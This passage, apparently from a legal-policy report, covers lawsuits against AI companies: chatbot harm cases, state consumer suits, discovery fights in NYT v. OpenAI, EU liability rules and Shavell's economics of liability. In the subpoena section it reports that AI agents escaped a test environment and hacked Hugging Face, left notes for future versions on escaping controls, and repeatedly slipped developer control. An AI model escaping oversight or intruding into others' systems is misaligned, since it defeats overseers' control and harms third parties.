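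If a court accepts her account, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it could not have known. It makes that argument in the Florida shooting cases, and also says it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, it told a federal court in California that it should not be held to psychotherapists' duty to alert authorities to a patient's credible threats (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A duty like that would require AI companies to read and report private conversations on a large scale, which some users would consider a harm in itself.

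A plaintiff claiming deceptive marketing has to show that the company misled its customers, for instance about how safe a chatbot is for children. Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a community. States have brought both kinds of claim against OpenAI.

### Four barriers

Many companies' terms of use include arbitration clauses. Yu and colleagues found that defendants in AI cases regularly invoke them. The clauses work best against paying adult customers. The woman whose ex-boyfriend stalked her did not agree to ChatGPT's terms on his behalf, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. Even against ordinary users, a clause may not cover every claim. In September 2026 a federal judge in California refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users' competition claims into arbitration, but dismissed their antitrust claim (Law360's *ChatGPT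 Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. It has ended cases before anyone examined the technology. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court ruled that the law barred claims over Facebook's recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, without deciding whether the recommendations had done any harm.

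Section 230 fits chatbots less well because the company's own model writes the answers. Plaintiffs can also sue over a product's design instead of its content. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable on that theory for harm to a young user, and the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge had told jurors not to base liability on anything Section 230 protects, and found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content. Meta expects to win on appeal.

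The First Amendment, which protects free speech, may be a more serious obstacle to suits over chatbots. Chatbots produce words, and American courts have long been reluctant to hold people liable for words that influenced someone to do harm. The defence also applies when a state government sues, because a state cannot punish protected speech by calling it a nuisance.

The remaining barrier is causation. Companies can fight hard on this point, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raine family, which Thubron describes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. OpenAI says Adam Raine broke its terms of use by asking about suicide. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, that he had increased the dose of a medication that worsened his depression, and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer called the response "disturbing".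 The chat logs OpenAI relies on are under seal, so outsiders cannot check its account against them.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his estate sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both cases continue, partly because whether ChatGPT contributed to her death is a separate question from whether it contributed to his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

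### Garcia v. Character Technologies, step by step

Megan Garcia's lawsuit got further through these barriers than most. Her son Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after forming an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. According to court documents cited in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026), just before his death he was messaging a bot that encouraged him to "come home" to it.

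Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Google had rehired both founders weeks earlier in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and unfair business practices.

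The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It cited earlier suits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, as Courthouse News reported, and argued that "the medium makes no difference". On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead.

Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. That left the question open, and the company could have raised it again once both sides had gathered evidence.

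She then ruled that Character.AI was a product when Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its lack of age checks and of ways to report problems, but not when they concerned ideas or expressions within it. On negligence, Conway found that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app. She let the claim for failure to warn proceed because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers. Conway also allowed the claim for deceptive practices, which concerned characters that insisted they were real people or carried labels such as "Therapist". She dismissed a claim for intentionally inflicting emotional distress because she did not find the company's conduct outrageous.

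Google also stayed in the case. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, and that Google helped integrate it into the app and supplied cloud computing. Conway thought this could make Google liable as a component maker. She also thought Google might have known the product was defective, because its staff had raised concerns about such models before the company decided in 2021 not to release this one.

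In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman attacks nearly every part of the ruling. He thinks words strung together are plainly speech, no matter what machine produced them. He also thinks there is no real line between an app's defects and its content, because nobody can describe the defect without describing what the app does. And he warns that the court's reasoning about Google could make any developer liable for whatever other companies build with its model.

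Goldman is probably right about speech and partly right about design. A missing age check is a design choice that a jury can judge without reading any messages. But the most disturbing fact in the case was a message, and Garcia's lawyers would have struggled to separate it from the app's design at trial. Goldman's warning about component makers matters most for frontier developers, many of which sell access to their models to other businesses.

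Neither arbitration nor Section 230 plays a part in Goldman's account of the ruling. Conway did not have to decide what caused Sewell's death, because she was ruling only on a motion to dismiss. The question was still undecided in January 2026, when the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and with the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. No jury had heard any evidence, and the terms were not public when the settlement was announced.

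### Whether the suits changed the products

Character.AI announced new safety measures on the day Garcia sued, according to an Associated Press report in The Independent. Such measures take more than a day to design and build, so the company may have been working on them anyway, or it may have known the suit was coming and hurried. The timing at least suggests that it wanted to have a response ready for reporters.

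A bigger change came in autumn 2025, when the company said it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The timing suggests that Garcia's lawsuit had an influence. The change came about a year after she sued and a few months after Conway's ruling, and it affected the group of users at the centre of her case. But the company attributed it only to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. No judge had ordered the change, the settlement came later, and regulators were also pressing the company about children. Lawsuits probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. Internal documents might have shown this if the case had gone to trial.

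The evidence is similar for ChatGPT. Thubron writes that OpenAI made several changes as a result of the Raine suit, including stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s, but gives no evidence of how the company reached that decision. A month later, OpenAI relaxed some of its restrictions on mental health topics. A company can reverse a voluntary change at any time, but it has to go back to the judge to change a court order.

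Lawsuits may also have helped push Character.AI into bankruptcy in October 2026, though they were not the main cause. The company blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But its finances were poor even without the lawsuits. Its computing costs in 2024 were $13.8 million a month, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on reporting by 404 Media.

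The company hopes to resolve all the remaining legal claims together through the bankruptcy, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. On December 2 it announced a buyer for its platform, subject to court approval. The buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18, a condition that Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* links to objections from 42 state attorneys general. The connection is easier to see here than in Garcia's case, because the officials publicly raised a specific objection and the terms of the sale largely met it within weeks.

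### Public suits over harm to users

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI told families ChatGPT was safe and reliable while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and left children addicted. It brings claims for deceptive and unfair practices and for public nuisance. Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable because, it says, he chose which features to release.

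The complaint also quotes Greg Brockman's private notes about OpenAI's commitment to the nonprofit, which had come out at the Musk trial a few weeks earlier. Musk's lawsuit failed, but it supplied material for a very different case. Florida uses the notes to portray OpenAI as a company that says one thing and plans another, although they aren't evidence of whether ChatGPT is safe.

On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers and their complaints share long passages, but each filed in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as false claims of safety, especially to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT has assisted with violence, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and that OpenAI has collected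 children's data without proper consent. They also raise computer crimes by AI agents, and Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tested such agents. Some of the relief they seek would restrict how OpenAI develops models. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for younger users.

On November 17, Oregon brought its own suit over harm to users, and the Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued. No court has ruled on whether the allegations in any of these cases are true.

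Consumer protection law helps a state avoid several barriers that families face. A state has not agreed to ChatGPT's terms of use, so an arbitration clause should not bind it. Section 230 protects a service from liability for other people's words, not for its own advertising. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising. A state that proves OpenAI misled parents may not also have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

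In a case about marketing, the court decides whether a product is as safe as its maker said, not whether it is safe enough. If Florida won only on deception, OpenAI could comply partly by promising less. The public nuisance claim addresses the danger itself, but Florida would have to show that ChatGPT endangers the community, and the court would again face the arguments over free speech and causation.

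Private plaintiffs are filing cases faster than courts are deciding them. Four people or families sued OpenAI in San Francisco on the same day as the eight states. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, filed one of these suits. They allege that ChatGPT failed to alert anyone in the 23 days after he asked it about ending his life. They want OpenAI to keep children off ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by planning how she should reduce her medication (Field, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, 2026).

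### Rules made by whichever cases arrive

All these plaintiffs are helping to shape the law on AI, though few of them set out to. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, the essay that treats judges as regulators of AI, the law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman explains that a judge who applies an old law to a new technology has to fill gaps in that law, and later judges may follow the result. Companies also adjust to a ruling before anyone sues them. Other developers may copy more data if a court excuses one for copying it, or settle or abandon a project if the court holds that developer liable.

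One advantage she sees is that a lawsuit can put a problem before legislators, even if the plaintiff loses. In Garcia, for example, the plaintiff testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025, while her case was pending, and cited her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and the judge's order (Garcia, 2025).

But the first cases filed may not be representative of later ones. Solow-Niederman examined 14 private suits over generative AI filed by October 2023. Well-known authors, artists or large companies brought many of them, and most were in a single federal district in northern California. People with less money, or with injuries that are harder to put a price on, were largely missing. Later figures from Yu and colleagues partly support this. Intellectual property is still the most common subject of disputes over AI itself, but individuals appear as plaintiffs slightly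 more often than corporations, in 150 opinions compared with 138.

Solow-Niederman also discusses *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a copyright suit over a legal search tool trained on short case summaries. She feared that a broad ruling would influence cases about chatbots trained on very different material. In September 2026, the appeals court ruled against Ross but distinguished the search tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That distinction makes the broad influence she feared less likely.

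Suits over injury now carry the same danger. Judges are working out what AI developers owe the public mainly from cases about chatbots and people in distress, because those cases have identifiable victims and grieving families. A rule that works for a companion app for teenagers may work badly for a model that writes software or runs experiments. The incidents that worry safety researchers most, such as a model escaping its developer's control without hurting anyone, may give no private party grounds to sue.

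Solow-Niederman's main remedy is more litigation, from a wider range of people, so that no single case has too much influence. That would require helping people who cannot afford to sue, and it would add to courts' workload. She also suggests that the first judges to face a new technology should rule narrowly. Conway did roughly this when she declined to decide "at this stage" whether a chatbot's output is speech. The parties then settled, so a ruling on that question will have to wait until another plaintiff sues.

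## Getting facts from the company, and how long it takes

Users can keep what a chatbot wrote to them, but the company holds most of the records of how it trained and tested the chatbot. A plaintiff can demand those records in discovery, and an attorney general can demand them before suing. Both processes can be slow, and the public often sees only part of what the company hands over. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and by mid-November 2026 the judge had still not decided whether OpenAI broke the law by training ChatGPT on the newspaper's articles.

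### Demands, objections and secrecy

In discovery, each side can demand documents and sworn answers from the other and from outsiders. OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Federal rules limit these demands to material that is relevant and worth the cost of producing. A company may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, but it normally has to list them. A judge decides what else must be handed over if the two sides can't agree.

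A company usually cannot refuse to hand over a document just because it contains trade secrets. Instead, the judge issues a protective order, which lets the other side's lawyers and experts read the document but restricts what else they may do with it. If they quote it in a court filing, they may have to file that passage under seal, and the public gets a copy with the passage blacked out. Protective orders spare judges a separate dispute over every sensitive document, but they may also prevent a plaintiff's lawyers from warning anyone outside the case about a danger they discover.

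A confidential settlement can keep the company's documents secret permanently. The parties often agree to return or destroy them, and the plaintiff may promise not to discuss them.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times accuses OpenAI and its backer Microsoft of copying millions of articles to build products that compete with it. The companies rely on fair use, an exception that sometimes lets people use copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors, including whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar cases joined the suit before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025.

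One of the longest arguments was over users' conversations. Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that the news organisations first asked for 120 million ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions OpenAI had preserved. OpenAI offered 20 million, and the news organisations accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search that sample for the plaintiffs' works and hand over only the conversations that matched.

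Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, rejected the proposal in November, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. Wang reasoned that conversations without any copied text could still matter because they could help show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for the news. OpenAI also argued that handing over unrelated chats would invade its users' privacy. Stein took their privacy seriously but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protected it enough. He also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had chosen to send their words to OpenAI. That is true, but probably few of them expected a newspaper's lawyers to read those words.

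The sample has so far given OpenAI one of its best pieces of evidence. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats, and that the publishers' own experts found similarly low rates. If these findings are right, ChatGPT rarely recites articles. But they don't settle the question that led Wang to order OpenAI to produce the logs, because a chatbot can replace a news story by summarising it.

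The two sides have also fought over how OpenAI handled this evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI opposed sanctions that could have barred it from relying on the sample. It denied breaking an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). OpenAI was still relying on the sample in October.

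Depositions and internal messages have helped the publishers more. CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense* reported that parts of a sealed filing became public on September 17, 2026. In one message, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" and an existential threat to publishers. When colleagues told OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that staff had found a way around the Times's paywall, he replied "ah nice". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed under oath that chatbots had replaced some visits to the original source. Microsoft says he was describing how people's habits are changing, which is a separate matter from copyright.

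Microsoft had also recorded click-through rates for the Times and the Daily News that were 83–93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine, according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. The privacy expert Alan Chapell told Digiday that Turley's words probably destroy the fair use defence, while other legal experts thought the documents were damaging but not decisive. The second view seems safer, because the publishers' lawyers chose the quotations to win a motion, and a judge could accept that chatbots take readers from newspapers and still find that training itself is fair use. The click-through figures are harder to explain away than an executive's choice of words, although they measure the effect of Copilot's use of search results more directly than the effect of training.

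Plaintiffs in one lawsuit can also get evidence from another. *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL* (Weld, 2026) reported that in May 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to give the New York plaintiffs three executives' depositions from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk had lost his case four days before that report.

In September the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. They filed replies on October 23. OpenAI's is 37 pages and the publishers' is 76, but the full versions are still under seal and the public can read only redacted ones, according to PayAuthors' item on OpenAI's brief and its *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). On November 6 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including Hollywood unions supporting the publishers and library associations supporting OpenAI.

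The judge could rule one way on training and another on reproducing web pages. The publishers' motion covers only training, but ChatGPT also looks up web pages and uses them in its answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair use and that reproducing fetched pages probably was not, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the judge agreed, each side would have something to appeal.

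Meanwhile, other courts are changing the law that applies to the case. *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (Weld, 2026) reports that on December 4 the federal appeals court above Stein's revived two other media companies' claims against OpenAI over the removal of copyright information from their articles. The publishers before Stein also have a claim under the statute that covers such removal, and OpenAI disputes that claim.

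### California's subpoenas to OpenAI

A state attorney general can start earlier by sending an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents and answers, while still working out whether anyone broke the law. If the company objects, the state may have to ask a court to enforce the demand.

Several states used this power after July 2026, when AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests. Alabama asked for the name of every employee involved in the intrusion or the testing that led to it, and all documents about either. The state also asked about other unauthorised intrusions, and about reports that models had left notes, apparently for future versions of themselves, on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

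In its eighth and ninth requests, which may be the most revealing, Alabama asks OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who ever raised a concern about the safety of model testing, and to produce the documents about those concerns. The answers would help show whether managers knew of the danger beforehand, which matters a great deal in a negligence or deception case, but they would also expose employees who thought they were complaining privately. The subpoena forbids OpenAI to destroy relevant documents and requires it to account for any that no longer exist, including who destroyed them and why.

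California served its own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the request only in general terms, as additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing the information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

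California sued about seven weeks later. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information and had published detailed technical and independent reports on the hack.

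Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI could have talked to the state at length and still withheld its internal records. Seven weeks is also a short time to answer a broad request, though the state apparently did not think more time would help. According to the complaint, OpenAI did tell the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing.

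California gained the right to discovery by suing, and a judge can punish OpenAI if it refuses to comply. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state is also encouraging anyone with relevant information to come forward, which presumably includes OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI faces many overlapping demands of this kind. By June, 42 states had subpoenaed it about advertising, health data, its treatment of children and ChatGPT's tendency to flatter users, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa leads a group of 15 states asking about the Hugging Face hack, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI companies. The overlap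 wastes effort, but it also makes it risky for OpenAI to give different investigators different answers.

### The argument that delay decides cases

In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, an essay from May 2026, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues that when courts are slow to answer a legal question, the delay also changes their answer. Some of the main legal questions about generative AI, including whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work, were obvious soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Plaintiffs have since filed at least 105 copyright suits against AI companies, but few have produced an answer.

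While the cases dragged on, companies and investors spent enormous sums on the assumption that training was legal. Lawyers call such commitments reliance interests. Wilf-Townsend points out that the combined 2026 AI spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would rank 25th among the world's national economies. Fair use law is open enough for a careful judge to rule either way. Wilf-Townsend thinks such a judge will hesitate to choose the answer that could wreck an industry, even if the same judge might have chosen it in 2023.

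He illustrates the difference in pace by comparing Anthropic's growth with the progress of the Times case. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current sales projected over a full year, rose from $4 billion to $9 billion in the second half of 2025 and reached nearly $20 billion in the first three months of 2026. In the opening months of 2026, the Times case went from docket entry 1,082, a request for logs from Microsoft's Copilot, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

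The comparison is loose, because Anthropic is not a party to the Times case and docket entries count every filing, however trivial. The docket had passed 1,300 entries when Wilf-Townsend wrote and had reached at least 2,462 by November, partly because of the dozens of outside briefs. By that measure the case had sped up, yet Stein still had not ruled on fair use. The lack of a ruling while the companies' revenue multiplied is better evidence for the argument than the docket count.

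Better support came in September, when the US Justice Department backed OpenAI. It told Stein that a ruling for the publishers would hinder American prosperity and cited benefits to national security, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). That argument would have been weaker in 2023. The sums at stake also weigh against a ruling for the publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works. At $750 each, the usual statutory minimum for infringement, damages would be $8.1 billion, though OpenAI disputes both the count and the method.

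Other cases show that courts can move faster, and that speed does not reliably help plaintiffs.

| Case | Filed | Ruling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Most claims may proceed, May 2025 | 7 months |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | Training is fair use, but keeping pirated books is not, June 2025 | 10 months |
| Musk v. OpenAI | August 2024 | Verdict for OpenAI, May 2026 | 21 months |
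| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | None on fair use by mid-November 2026 | Almost 3 years so far |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | 2020 | Appeals court rejects fair use, September 2026 | About 6 years |

*Bartz* is awkward for Wilf-Townsend because Judge William Alsup ruled on training in under a year and still sided with the developer, so delay may not be what has kept authors from winning on that question. Wilf-Townsend reads the case differently, noting that Alsup held Anthropic liable only on the narrower ground of piracy, which led to a $1.5 billion settlement without threatening the way companies train models. Both readings are possible because AI was already a huge business by mid-2025, and no court had ruled on training large language models before it became one.

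*Ross* is roughly what Wilf-Townsend would predict, though it looks like a stronger counterexample because the developer lost after the longest delay in the table. Ross, which made the legal search tool, was only a start-up, so a judge could rule against it without upsetting a large industry. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) reports that the court treated the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and rejected Ross's claim that the future of legal AI was at stake.

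He thinks delay can hurt AI companies too. Hospitals unsure who would be liable for a mistake may decide not to use AI at all. His example of a fast ruling is the injunction Anthropic won against the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Without it, he writes, the company would have suffered for as long as the case lasted. But in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

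The argument is therefore probably right about some cases but too broad as a general rule. It is strongest when the plaintiff wants to undo something many people have come to depend on. Musk's failed attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring is a good example, because OpenAI completed the change before the trial. Delay matters less in a suit over one person's death, because the family can still receive damages years later without threatening an industry. However, other users may stay at risk in the meantime.

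Wilf-Townsend wants judges to move faster and to put less value on gathering further facts. But the publishers, at least, have gained a good deal from this slow process. If Stein had ruled in 2024, he would not have had the 20 million chats, Turley's message or Microsoft's click-through figures. A judge could first decide whatever does not depend on such evidence, but fair use depends partly on it, because the effect on the market is one of the four fair use factors.

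Wilf-Townsend also suggests that legislators rely less on private lawsuits. They could give agencies power to make and enforce rules, set clear lines for liability, or create safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. They could also use independent auditors or change court procedure. Clear rules would help most, because companies would know their legal position before investing. But a legislature would have to agree on those rules, and he has little confidence in Congress. Agencies can face delays too. California had a subpoena and a large legal staff, but by its own account it still ended up in court without the records it wanted.

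### What European plaintiffs will have to prove

The European Union is trying to address this problem by reducing what an injured person has to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It also expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, which American courts have not settled.

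Many European legal systems have nothing as broad as American discovery. Article 9 of the directive therefore requires that national courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. The injured person must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court may order only what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. A European judge would be unlikely to use this rule to make a company hand over anything like 20 million chat logs.

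If the defendant does not disclose the evidence as ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.

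A further presumption could matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its effect, even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The court then presumes whichever point the claimant has shown to be likely. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. A company that withholds its test records therefore risks losing the case because it didn't produce them, whereas in an American court the plaintiff often has to win a separate dispute over sanctions first.

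The directive would not help the Times, because it covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not copyright. Only individuals can claim, so a company like Hugging Face could not use it either. It does cover medically recognised psychological harm, which could help families in cases like Garcia's. But under its preamble, information is not a product, so a chatbot maker could still argue that the family's claim is really about the chatbot's words. And since the directive does not cover products that were already on the market, courts may take years to settle how the presumptions apply to AI.

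In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that use AI systems built by others, and it could have applied to harms such as discrimination. People who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked a court for evidence before suing. Courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had led to the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

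Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads both texts as official recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in gathering evidence. Tran also warns that AI systems operate across national borders, where liability law mostly stops. The new directive partly addresses this by letting people sue an importer or representative in the EU when the manufacturer is elsewhere. Claims that the abandoned proposal would have covered still depend on each member state's fault and evidence rules, which differ considerably.

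## What damages, settlements and penalties make a company do

Most people who sue AI companies ask for money. The prospect of paying damages may persuade a company to prevent the harm. How well this works depends on how much the company could lose, how likely it is to lose it, and what prevention would cost. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books it could probably have bought for a small fraction of that. Damages give a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe it could never pay for.

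### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives a standard account of when liability controls a risk better than regulation. In his account, the answer depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely the company is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

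Liability often works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than regulators do. A company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest effective precaution itself, whereas a regulator may demand the wrong one. Frontier developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they can still misjudge the danger. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability may then favour the wrong companies, because the developers keenest to release powerful models will be those that think their own models are safest, whether or not they are right.

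Liability also tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody sues, while inspectors have to visit careful companies as well as careless ones.

A company has less reason to prevent a harm if it could pay for only part of it, or if the victims may never discover who caused it. Both problems strengthen the case for regulation, and both are serious for frontier AI. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that either liability or regulation could work better than the other, but that using both is generally better than using one alone. Regulators make mistakes because they lack information, and liability can correct some of those mistakes. Regulation sets a minimum level of precaution for companies that don't expect to pay for the harm they cause.

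### The judgment-proof problem

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell showed how this affects behaviour before any accident. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment the same as a possible $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they can lose. Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

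A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of a precaution with what the precaution saves it:

chance of a successful suit × reduction in the chance of an accident × the harm, or the most the company can lose if that is less

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could spend $2 billion to cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.05%. Society's expected loss would fall by 0.05% of $10 trillion, or $5 billion, so the precaution would be well worth the money. But if the developer can lose at most $100 billion, its own expected loss would fall by only $50 million, even if the victims were certain to win in court. It would therefore have no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

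| Most the company can lose | Chance of a successful suit | What the precaution saves it | Worth $2 billion to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | $50 million | No |
| $100 billion | 20% | $10 million | No |
| $1.3 trillion | 100% | $650 million | No |
| $1.3 trillion | 20% | $130 million | No |
| $10 trillion | 100% | $5 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion | 20% | $1 billion | No |

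Even a company that could pay for all the damage from the catastrophe would skip the precaution if its victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning in court. It would take the precaution only if it put their chance above 40%.

The $1.3 trillion in the table is roughly Anthropic's market value at the end of its first day of public trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its shareholders could lose about that much, but victims could collect far less, because much of a company's market value is expected future profit that a catastrophe would probably wipe out. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to go public. It raised roughly $100 billion more in November.

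The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, because a company that takes reasonable care escapes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If courts treated the $2 billion precaution as part of reasonable care, a company with $100 billion to lose would save $100 million by taking it, twice as much as under strict liability but still far less than the precaution costs. The company would need $2 trillion at stake to break even, and it would have to guess correctly what a court would later call reasonable.

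Judges can make the problem worse by limiting a company's liability for very large harms. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes do this because they think an enormous or open-ended bill would be unfair. But the threat of damages adds little to a company's other reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as the risk that its own employees and customers could be among the victims.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

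Pirated books are a far easier case for liability because Anthropic could have bought the books, copyright law made clear whom the authors could sue, and the company had enough money to pay.

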